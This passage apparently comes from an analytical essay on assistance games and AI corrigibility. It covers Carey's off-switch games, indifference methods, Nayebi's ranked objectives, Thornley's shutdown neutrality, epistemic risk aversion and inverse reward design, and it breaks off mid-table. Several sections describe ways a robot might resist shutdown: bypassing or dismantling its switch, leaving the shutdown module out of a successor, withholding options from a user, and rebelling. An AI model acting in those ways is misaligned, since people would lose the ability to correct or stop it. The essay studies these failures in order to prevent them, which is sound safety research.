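The word "interference" has the same problem. Emmons and colleagues prefer it to "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate, if less certain, beliefs about the world. But a user who didn't know that her assistant sometimes disguises the options would believe that one of the computers had graphics processors. She could reasonably call that deception, even if it later got her the machine she wanted.

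These examples don't show how often real assistants would face such incentives, and Garber and colleagues leave that question open. They also show that finding an optimal pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. A trained system might therefore settle on a worse policy and wait more or less than is optimal.

Requiring a robot to wait gives little protection if the human has to decide without the relevant information. Telling her what the robot knows is more useful. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold information and let users override this. The assistant in the CUDA example might add a line saying it has hidden six incompatible versions, with an option to show them. But an assistant that can add such a line could just as well list every version and mark the ones that won't work.

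## Deference when the robot's model of human reward is wrong

Suppose someone programming the garage robot types a plus sign instead of a minus. The robot now believes that throwing out the boxes is worth +10 if the human sees them as clutter and +50 if she treasures them. It still doesn't know which is true, and it still tries to maximise her reward. But when she shouts "stop", it has no reason to listen, because it thinks she would be better off without the boxes either way.

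A wrong model of human reward is an example of *model misspecification*, an error in the robot's set of possible rewards, its prior, or its model of how the human chooses. The off-switch theorem assumes no such errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, dropped this assumption in a series of small games and found that the robot could then lose its reasons for obeying.

### A sign error

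In Carey's games, the reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to take it. In the simplest game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 - 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and -50 if θ = 1. The robot has the correct reward function in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and 54 if θ = 1. The robot doesn't know that its reward function might be wrong.

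The robot assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise recommends one at random. A working robot therefore follows her advice, which earns 2 when θ = 0 and 1 when θ = 1, or 1.5 on average. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says, because it expects that action to earn either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1.

Carey asks whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected reward. She doesn't. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, and each of these costs 50, which takes 2.5 off the expected value of the game. The best she can achieve is

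0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 - 0.05 × 50 = -1.05.

Adding a shutdown button lets the human order the robot to shut down, for a payoff of 0, after it chooses the risky action but before the action takes effect. If the robot decides whether to obey, the human's best expected reward is still -1.05, because a faulty robot believes that continuing is worth at least 2, so it treats the order as one of her rare mistakes and carries on.

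The button does help if the robot's designers hard-code it to shut down on command, whatever it believes. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty robot earns 0, so the expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

(She can do even better by recommending the risky action when θ = 0, since both robots then earn 2. This raises the average to 1.45.)

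But a hard-coded response protects the human only if the robot gives her a chance to press the button. In Carey's next game, the robot can reach the risky payoff by another route that bypasses the button. A faulty robot takes that route because the human might order a shutdown by mistake, and avoiding the button is the only sure way to prevent this. The loss of 50 then occurs in 5% of cases again, which makes the expected value negative again.

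Carey's numbers make the harm from the error look especially large. In the garage, a 10% chance of the sign error lowers the average payoff only from 9 to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, because the human rarely treasures the boxes. The games show that a robot's uncertainty about human reward gives no protection when every reward it considers possible favours the same harmful action, but not how much harm such errors would do in practice.

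### Three attempted repairs

A designer could give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot then shuts down when told, but a working robot also prefers shutting down to doing anything useful, so the human gets 0 from either robot.

Armstrong's idea of indifference avoids this by giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would otherwise have received. In the simpler of the two versions Carey tries, this reward equals what the robot expects to receive from the moment it reaches the button. Once there, the robot is indifferent to shutting down, but before then it may still have a reason to take another route.

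If the detour slightly lowers the robot's payoff, the robot goes past the button, and the human can secure 0.9 as before. If the detour slightly raises its payoff, the robot avoids the button and the expected value is negative. Carey thinks the second case is just as realistic, because the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. For example, a garage robot that expected a payoff of 10 with or without a shutdown would dismantle its shutdown switch to make a bracket worth 0.01. For the same reason, a robot might remove the part of itself that responds to shutdown commands, or leave this part out of a successor.

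In the other version, the added reward equals the reward the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. The robot is then indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, so its objective often doesn't determine what it will do. Designers could break ties by making the robot defer to the human, but it would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown. Carey objects that this defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Each of the four requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent fails in at least one of Carey's games.

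Carey and Everitt later proposed a version called causal indifference. It adds the agent's scores in two hypothetical cases, one where someone sets the human's instruction from outside to "carry on" and one where they set it to "shut down". The agent earns its normal utility in the "carry on" case and loses a large amount k in the "shut down" case if it doesn't shut down. Because the instruction is fixed in each case, the agent can't improve its total by changing how likely each instruction is. It also has a reason not to bypass its switch or build a helper that ignores shutdown commands, since it would lose k in the "shut down" case if it did either.

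This is a substantial improvement, but an agent that gains nothing by influencing the human's instruction also has no incentive to help her give the right one. Carey and Everitt's guarantee must therefore assume that she will know when to say "shut down" and that shutting down does no harm on average.

### Why more evidence does not help

The off-switch theorem shows that waiting for a rational human is best according to the robot's own beliefs. The proof also holds for the faulty robot, but this robot is certain that the action is good, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting.

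Carey points out that the off-switch theorem and a similar result by Milli and colleagues both require the robot's beliefs about the human's reward to be correct, meaning that it has the correct posterior over θ. If this premise fails, what looks best to the robot may be bad for the human.

The robot does not notice its mistake, however many times the human refuses. Under the faulty reward function, a rational human would recommend the risky action whether θ was 0 or 1. The robot therefore considers a recommendation of the safe action equally unlikely in both cases, and Bayes' rule leaves its belief at 50%. Even if it did learn θ, it would still prefer the risky action.

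The robot can't conclude that its reward function has the wrong sign, no matter how many safe recommendations it hears, because that is not one of the hypotheses it compares. Carey notes that errors in the prior can cause the same problem, and that a bad discount rate can cause related ones.

In the test proposed by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model explains the human's orders. This would catch some errors of this kind, but Carey describes one it would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and represents both as a single action. When the human orders the good action, the robot's prediction looks perfectly accurate, so the robot passes the test. It then starts to choose for itself and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

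### A button for when everything else fails

A defender of assistance games can reply that any safety method fails if someone builds it wrongly. A programmer who gets a sign wrong in the reward function could also connect the shutdown button to the wrong circuit. On this view, Carey's games show only that designers should check their code.

Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, including when the robot has received an instruction and refused to follow it. It makes little sense for such a button to depend on the reward function, the prior and the robot's classification of actions all being free of critical errors. Designers would also have to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so they would need approximations,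 which could also contain mistakes.

Carey would prefer a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Engineers could then check this module thoroughly without having to prove the whole system correct. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and preferably a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward function was wrong. Carey thinks such a system could be described within the CIRL framework, but he doesn't provide one.

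In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is less worried about agents resisting shutdown. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might be very harmful, especially if people can express how strongly they feel. An agent that still caused a catastrophe after an emphatic warning would have to be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thorstad thinks people who expect such agents need to defend that expectation, and that the difficulty of perfect alignment doesn't establish it.

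Carey's faulty robot fits Thorstad's description, and a single sign error is enough to produce it. This proves that such confusion is possible, but not that it is likely. If protecting against it had no drawbacks, designers could do so without settling how likely it is, but every proposal that doesn't rely on uncertainty about reward has some drawback.

### Ranked objectives

Nayebi's proposal is to make deference an objective in its own right. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), the agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

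1. Wait for the human's approval (+1 for waiting, -1 for acting or switching itself off).
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things (+1 if every statement is true, otherwise -1).
4. Avoid changing what it would be possible to achieve later.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights are far enough apart that doing better at the task can never make up for acting without approval, lying or causing an avoidable side effect. In the garage, where the task reward stays between -50 and 50, the task could have a weight of 1 and the other objectives weights of 230, 130, 120 and 110, in order. (This assumes that any side effect scores -1. If smaller side effects are possible, the weights have to be larger.) Acting without asking would lower the robot's weighted deference score from +230 to -230, which is more than the other objectives together could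 make up.

Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits in a one-step version of the partially observable off-switch game. The proof requires the task reward to be bounded, but it doesn't require the reward to be correct. A garage robot with the sign error would therefore still wait, and the human could stop it. Unlike an ordinary assistance-game robot, it would wait no matter how confident it was or how often she made mistakes.

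The drawback is that the robot can never act on its own judgement, even when the human is much less reliable. For example, a self-driving car with these priorities would ask a toddler passenger for permission. The robot can still tell the human what it has found in the boxes, if the objective of avoiding side effects leaves it free to choose that message.

Waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi uses two cases to show that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. In one, a task is worth -2 to the human and switching off is worth -1, but she approves everything. The corrigible agent waits, tells the truth, gets her approval and does the task, which leaves her with -2. In the other, the task is worth a small positive amount and switching off is worth 0. An agent that disables its switch and does the task without asking benefits her, but it is not corrigible.

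Nayebi makes the same two assumptions as Carey and Everitt, about the human's judgement and harmless shutdown, to guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. The scheme therefore requires the robot to know less about human reward, but it still relies heavily on the human's judgement.

The agent can also tolerate small errors in its objectives. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or causing an avoidable side effect) is at most proportional to the error in the agent's objectives and planning. But he measures the error in the objectives by the largest mistake in any possible history's total score. In the garage, a sign error in the deference objective would change that score by 460, which would make the bound useless.

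This is still progress if deference is easier to specify than human reward. It clearly is easier in a one-step game, because the designer only has to check whether the robot waited. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to a stop token, and truthfulness by the accuracy of its factual claims. A model could score well on these proxies without deferring or being honest in new situations.

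Deference is also harder to guarantee when the agent plans ahead. Nayebi extends his result to games with many steps, but only if the weights are large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain later by misbehaving now. He acknowledges that if each step counts for at least half as much as the one before, raising the weight on deference isn't enough, and designers would have to limit rewards in some other way. In fact, without such limits, his conditions can all hold only if each step counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before, and such an agent would hardly plan at all.

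Nayebi motivates the separate objectives with a proof that maximising a single reward can't satisfy all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment. However, his own agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its five objectives. The environments in the proof let the agent replace its reward with a much higher one, which it can't do in his one-step game. His agent is obedient because waiting has a large weight, and separating the objectives mainly makes it easier to see what the agent will put first.

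The agent's successors have to inherit the same objectives. If someone alters a successor, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop). Nayebi shows, however, that checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### No preference about the time of shutdown

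Thornley (2024) sets a weaker goal. His robot may act without asking, but it shouldn't resist being switched off. In *The shutdown problem*, he proves that under fairly weak assumptions, agents that care whether their shutdown button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome they prefer. He argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient they are, the more they will give up to act on it.

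A person who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is slightly improved. But a small improvement may not settle the choice for someone who can't rank the options, such as a clear garage and her father's letters. Thornley proposes training agents to have this kind of gap in their preferences between running for a longer time and a shorter one.

Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another if both last equally long, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two trajectories chooses between them at random.

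This seems to imply that the agent will toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley (2025) replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent in the real world never directly chooses how long it runs. Resistance might fail, and the humans might leave the agent running even if it doesn't resist, so each option gives some probability to every length of life. Thornley compares the agent to someone at an ice cream shop who has no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel, and so wouldn't pay a dollar to make one flavour more likely. Similarly, the agent won't give up anything to make a longer life more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

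His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes late shutdown much more likely:

| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in each column.

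This argument doesn't require the agent to have the right goal or to be uncertain about it. A neutral garage robot with the sign error wouldn't spend any effort disabling its switch. But it would have no reason to ask before throwing out the boxes, and the human would have to press the switch in time to save them. If the switch broke, the robot wouldn't give up any reward to repair it, whereas the uncertain robot in the off-switch game would give up to 5. Thornley acknowledges that his target is narrower than corrigibility, which includes repairing the switch.

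Neutrality also has exceptions. The paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that spot is the most convenient. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. The agent might also build new agents that resist shutdown, though he expects exact, neutral copies of itself to be much easier for it to make.

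A more troubling exception arises if the agent treats surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power. If surviving would lead it to expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2, resisting is better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, so neutrality doesn't rule out resistance. Thornley replies that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only weakly. In his example, this raises its chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. Serious resistance is therefore less likely, but that depends on how the agent interprets its own survival.

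A neutral agent can still make long-term investments. Thornley shows that, under some further assumptions, it scores an option by adding up the option's value for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, because the user gets the dollar whether shutdown is early or late. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. But if the investment returned only $1.50, the agent would take the dollar, even if it had a 99% chance of still running later and investing was worth almost 50% more on average. Designers could train it to give later shutdowns more weight, but the weights would stay the same when its real chance of survival changed.

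In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way of training agents to satisfy POST. Their agents collect coins in small grids and can press a button that delays shutdown. During training, the agents play each grid repeatedly without remembering their earlier choices, and get less reward for game lengths they have chosen often. For example, an agent that has chosen the longer game four times in a row gets 81% of the usual reward for choosing it again and 123% for choosing the shorter one. The method also divides the value of the coins by the most the agent could have collected in a game of that length, so longer games don't give more reward.

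The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly the agents divided their choices between lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins they collected given the length they chose. Two kinds of reinforcement learning agent scored about 0.75 on both measures on grids they hadn't seen in training, and were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. A language model that chose from written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

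This measure of usefulness does not show how much value an agent forgoes. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and collect one worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average, but still gets the maximum usefulness score. If the later coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and notes that the loss can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would prefer longer games, which is the preference they want to remove.

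The experiments don't test whether a neutral agent leaves its off switch alone. In these grids, pressing the button always delays shutdown, so a well-trained agent delays it half the time. Thornley's argument implies that the same agent will stop delaying shutdown once its choices have uncertain effects and resisting shutdown has a downside for it.

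## Epistemic risk aversion: whether uncertainty makes a robot cautious

A robot that never resists shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone shuts it down. The third claim about assistance games is that it probably won't, because a robot that is unsure what the human values will avoid drastic actions.

### What the property is

Let v(a, θ) be the average reward of option a, taken over chance events in the world, when the human's reward parameter is θ. The option's epistemic risk is the spread of v(a, θ) under the robot's belief about θ. Because v(a, θ) already averages over chance, this spread comes only from the robot's ignorance of what the human values.

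A robot is epistemically risk-averse if it ranks an option lower when this spread is wider and the mean is the same. It will therefore accept a lower expected reward for an option whose value to the human it knows. Suppose the garage robot could sweep the floor, which is certainly worth 3 to the human, or throw out the boxes, which is worth 4 on average but might be worth -50. A risk-neutral robot throws out the boxes because it considers only the mean, while a sufficiently risk-averse one sweeps the floor.

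Epistemic risk aversion is different from aversion to chance. A coin flip worth +104 to the human on heads and -96 on tails has an average value of 4 whatever θ is, so it carries no epistemic risk. A robot averse to chance might refuse that bet and still throw out the boxes.

A robot can also respect the human's attitude to risk without having one itself. If £100 is worth 10 to her and £200 is worth 15, an even chance of £200 is worth only 7.5, so a risk-neutral robot that knows this takes the £100 on her behalf. It would gamble for someone whose rewards favoured the gamble. The report series *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* considers how AI agents should respond to their users' attitudes to risk. It notes that most people are at least moderately risk-averse, and that people often don't maximise expected utility, so a reward function may not capture their attitudes fully. But the robot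 can't use the human's attitude to risk to decide what to do about the boxes, because she knows whether she treasures them and so faces no gamble.

Finally, an AI could be risk-averse about its own resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. An AI with bad goals might then accept modest pay instead of gambling on a rebellion. In the paper's main example, the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance people will keep their promise to pay. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. This safeguard is meant for AIs that don't share the human's payoff. An AI trained this way could still throw out the boxes without hesitation if its pay didn't depend on them.

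### From uncertainty to caution

The informal argument for epistemic risk aversion starts from the robot's uncertainty about what matters to the human. A drastic act changes many things at once, so it is likely to change something that matters to her, and if the act is irreversible, the robot can't correct the mistake when it finds out. A robot trying to serve her interests should therefore leave most things alone.

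In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says that the robot's behaviour will generally be "minimally invasive". He also says that even a robot that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give the human more actions to choose from.

But the informal argument is missing a step. If the robot doesn't know what matters, it also doesn't know which changes would be improvements. A drastic act could do great good as well as great harm, and a robot that maximises expected reward has a reason to hold back only if the harm outweighs the good on average.

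### Only the average counts

Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper shows that the spread of the robot's belief about θ matters little by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a game with a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence about θ. They prove that the robot's best policy in the deployment phase maximises reward for the mean of its belief. The proof extends a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir.

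The reasoning is short. The robot can see neither θ nor its rewards, so a given policy π leads to the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, whatever θ is. The order of the two averages (over θ and over what happens) therefore makes no difference:

E_θ[E_π[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ; θ)]] = E_π[Σ γᵗR̄(sₜ, aₜ)], where R̄(s, a) = E_θ[R(s, a; θ)].

The right side contains the robot's average reward function R̄ and nothing else about its belief. Two robots with the same R̄ have the same best policies, even if one is certain and the other has almost no idea what the human wants. (The paper states the theorem in terms of the mean θ. This amounts to the same thing if the reward is linear in θ, as it is in the paperclips-and-staples game. Otherwise the robot has to average the rewards themselves.)

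Suppose the robot could also convert the garage into a bedroom, and thinks this is equally likely to be worth +104 or -96 to the human. It has no one to ask, now or later.

| Option | Possible values to her | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the floor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Throw out the boxes | +10 (probability 0.9) or -50 (0.1) | 4 | 18 |
| Convert the garage | +104 (0.5) or -96 (0.5) | 4 | 100 |

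The robot is indifferent between the last two options and prefers either one to sweeping the floor or switching itself off. If the conversion were worth +1,000,004 or -999,996, the mean would still be 4, and the robot would still be willing to do it.

In the paperclips-and-staples game, the robot can prefer a gamble to an option with no risk. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 - θ, so 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. Suppose the robot believes θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.4.

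| The robot makes | Lowest value | Average value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 18 | 54 | 90 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 0 | 36 | 72 |

The robot makes 90 staples, although there is a 44% chance that they will be worth less than the guaranteed 50. A robot that knew θ was 0.4 would do the same.

With a uniform belief between 0 and 1, the robot makes 50 of each because 90 of either kind would be worth less on average (45), not because it is cautious. If it could make 101 of one kind, worth 50.5 on average, it would do so even though they might turn out to be worthless.

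In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it well known that an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with the average reward function. Russell likewise writes that uncertainty nobody can resolve "can be integrated out" of a decision, but that this is invalid when more evidence may arrive. A risk-neutral robot can therefore be cautious because it expects to learn more, or because its average reward function already penalizes change.

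### Asking first

If the robot can propose the conversion and wait for a rational human, she allows it when it is worth 104 and stops it when it is worth -96. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 104 = 52, compared with 4 for going ahead, so the robot's incentive to wait is 48. For the boxes it was 5. The earlier formula for human error implies that the robot should wait even for someone who makes the wrong choice up to 48% of the time.

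So the spread does matter when the robot can ask, and it makes the robot less likely to do harm. But this isn't a preference for the known. Suppose the robot has time for one job, and can either do something that is certainly worth 50 or propose the conversion. The proposal is worth 52, so the robot makes the proposal. The human's veto removes the losses and keeps the gains, which makes a wide spread attractive. (A financial option becomes more valuable as the price of the underlying share becomes more volatile, for the same reason.)

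A robot that can consult a reliable human will thus tend to seek out drastic proposals and depend on her to veto the bad ones. This is fine if her judgement is as good as the robot thinks. If the robot overestimates her judgement, an epistemically risk-averse robot that took the certain 50 would have been safer.

The robot doesn't have this reason to be cautious when nobody is there to answer, when the decision can't wait, or when the human errs too often or can't judge the proposal. It also loses this reason once it has learned all it can, which is the problem of fully updated deference. The robot may still be very unsure about the garage conversion at that point, but its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to wait.

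### Keeping options open

If the human can't answer now but will be able to later, the robot has a reason to avoid irreversible acts in the meantime. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the human reveals her whole reward function at some random time. The robot learns nothing about the function before then and can't affect when she reveals it. They compare the robot to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits within easy reach of many likely customers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

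They prove that the value of the robot's policy has two parts, its average reward before the human speaks and its ability to achieve whatever goal she then reveals. If she has the same probability p of speaking at each step, the robot should act as if its reward in state s were

R′(s) = (1 - p)E[R(s)] + pE[V*(s)],

with later rewards discounted by an extra factor of 1 - p per step. V*(s) is the most the robot could achieve from s if it knew the goal, and the average runs over all the goals the human might reveal. Destroying something that many possible goals require lowers the second term, so the robot tends to avoid it.

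Suppose the owner of the garage is on holiday and will decide about the boxes when she gets back. Throwing them out today is worth 4 on average. Letting her decide is worth 9 on the day she returns. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, that is worth 9 × 0.9ᵗ today if she returns in t days. This is about 4.3 for a seven-day holiday, so the robot keeps the boxes, and about 3.9 for an eight-day holiday, so it throws them out. The extra day changes the robot's decision even though it is equally unsure about the boxes in both cases.

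Turner and colleagues show that as the expected time of correction moves further into the future, the robot can't do better than maximise average reward, as in Theorem 2. The value of keeping options open also doesn't affect the robot's choice when every available action leaves the same options open.

Turner and his co-authors tested their criterion in two small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised only its given reward with one that also lost reward for changing its ability to achieve 20 randomly chosen goals. One world gave the agents an incentive to push a crate into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, and the other gave them an incentive to bump into a pacing person. The researchers scored each agent as if it received a new goal after ten steps, using 1,000 random goals. The agent with the penalty did better on 78% of the goals in the crate world but only 49%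 in the other, and the researchers don't know why the results differ. When the new goal itself penalised the side effect, this agent did far better in both worlds, as expected, since its method was designed to pass these tests.

The experiment compares an agent that uses an existing method for limiting side effects with one that ignores side effects. It supports using the game as a standard for judging such methods, but neither agent had worked out how to play the game.

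The theorem concerns the robot's ability to pursue future goals, whereas Russell's "empowering" actions expand the human's options. These two aims can conflict. A robot that kept the only key to the garage would be ready for almost any instruction, but the human could do less without the key. Turner and colleagues also warn that a robot which protects its own power may prevent people from correcting it, though this can't happen in their model because the human's message always arrives.

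### Leaving things as they are

A robot with nobody to ask, now or later, can still have a reason to leave the garage alone if it expects changes to make things worse. Russell bases his claim about minimally invasive behaviour on Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019). *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* points out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. The present state is therefore better than most of the states the robot might create, and acting is more likely than doing nothing to make it worse.

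The boxes show how this can work without any risk aversion. Suppose half of the people who see such boxes as clutter would have thrown them out by now, while people who treasure them would all have kept them. If the robot hasn't yet taken this into account, finding the boxes still on the shelf reduces the odds on "clutter" from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. The probability that the human treasures them rises to 0.18, and throwing them out is now worth

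0.82 × 10 - 0.18 × 50 ≈ -0.9.

A risk-neutral robot leaves them where they are. The evidence has changed its mean, and the spread still plays no part in the decision.

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm. For each possible reward function, it computes how someone with that reward might have behaved before the robot arrived, then searches for the reward function that makes the present state most probable. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. She has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot infers that she took care not to break it and goes round it too.

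They compared this with two simpler ways of making a robot careful. One penalises any change to the features of the present state, and the other penalises actions that make other states unreachable. A robot that only followed its instructions failed every test in the table.

| Test | Penalise any change | Penalise lost options | Infer from present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase that Alice had to walk round | Passes | Passes | Passes |
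| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The robot that penalised any change broke the toy train at once so that the train would stay in the same place. In the apple example, both penalties discouraged the robot from doing what Alice wanted. The inferring robot saw apples in a basket beside the trees and concluded that it should pick more.

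These results only partly support Russell's claim. The robot learns about particular preferences from the present state, and some of them require it to act. This information is more useful than general caution, but it doesn't imply that the robot will "generally" interfere as little as possible.

In the final test, Alice never had any reason to go near the distant vase, so its being intact is no evidence of whether she values it, and the robot breaks it. This assumes that the robot knows where she started. If it considers many possible starting points, it also considers paths on which she might have broken the vase. The robot learns least from the present state about things nobody has had a chance to affect, and an epistemically risk-averse robot would be especially careful with those.

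People also live with many things they dislike because they lack the time, money or skill to change them. If the owner of the garage has been too busy to clear it, the boxes would be there whether she treasured them or not. Their presence is then no evidence that she values them, and throwing them out is worth 4 again. This objection matters more for capable robots. The owner hasn't converted the garage herself, but that is little evidence of whether she would like a robot to do it in an afternoon. To make such distinctions, the robot needs to know how the world works and what people could have changed. Shah and his co-authors gave their robot this knowledge, along with a hand-written list of relevant features, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

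According to Rohin Shah's review of *Human Compatible*, Russell also argues that the robot should never give any hypothesis about human preferences a probability of zero. This may help the robot learn, but it doesn't necessarily make it cautious. Suppose the garage robot, back at its original odds, gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that throwing out the boxes is worth -1,000. The expected value falls from 4 to about -6, and the robot leaves them alone. If it gives another 1% to the hypothesis that throwing them out is worth +1,000, the expected value rises to 3.92, and the robot throws them out even though it is much less certain than it was at the start.

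The same problem came up with *inverse reward design*, a method that treats the reward function a designer wrote down as evidence about the intended one. In a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Shah explains that when an agent using this method first encounters lava, it becomes uncertain about the lava's reward, but the expected reward is still 0, so it has no reason to go around. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) adds a separate rule for planning under risk to make the agent avoid the lava.

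## Risk-averse planning and what it does to deference

In an assistance game, the robot maximises expected reward. A risk-averse planning rule departs from this by counting uncertainty against an option. Such a rule can keep a robot out of the lava, but it also changes how the robot treats its off switch.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, begins with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She writes a reward function, tries it on a map of dirt and grass, and is satisfied with the robot's behavior. Her function is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the reward she has in mind. She never thought about lava, so the value her function gives to lava is arbitrary.

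A robot that took the proxy literally would trust that value. The paper's robot instead asks what Alice probably intended, given what she wrote and where she tested it:

1. It works out how a robot following the proxy would behave on Alice's test map, and tallies the features it would meet there, such as squares of grass. Call the average tally φ̃.
2. For each possible intended reward, with weights w on the features, it calculates how good that behaviour would have been. This is w·φ̃.
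3. It assumes that Alice was more likely to write a proxy if it led to behaviour she would have liked: P(proxy | w) = exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w). Here k measures how good a designer she is, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written.
4. It combines this with its prior, using Bayes' rule, to get a posterior over intended rewards.

Z(w) takes the most computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy it includes. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies, and the other has the robot treat the behaviour as k demonstrations by Alice and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

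Alice's test map contains no lava, so the lava entry in the tally is zero for every proxy she could have written, and the lava weight drops out of the calculation. The robot learns a good deal about grass, but if its prior treats the weights as independent, its posterior for lava is exactly its prior. If that prior is also symmetric around zero, lava's expected reward is zero.

### Planning for the worst case

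Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step subtracts 1 from the payoff. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to each square of lava being worth -10, 0 or +10.

| Route | Lava worth -10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | -4 | 16 | 36 | 16 | -4 |
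| Detour | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises average reward over the posterior crosses the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava was harmless. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges this in its appendix. The researchers therefore had their robot sample weights from the posterior and choose the route whose worst result under any of those weights was best, which led it to take the detour.

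The "worst case" is therefore only the worst case in the sample. If the garage robot drew ten samples from its belief about the boxes, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them had the human treasuring the boxes, in which case it would throw them out. The researchers found a related problem with a robot that judges a whole route by one set of weights, because it needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every dangerous terrain. Their robot did much better when it could use a different sample for each step, since it then needed only one pessimistic sample per terrain. Using different samples also makes the robot more cautious than any single hypothesis about Alice would justify.

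### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method on simulated grid maps. Alice's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They ran four versions:

| Version | What the robot senses | How the proxy can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
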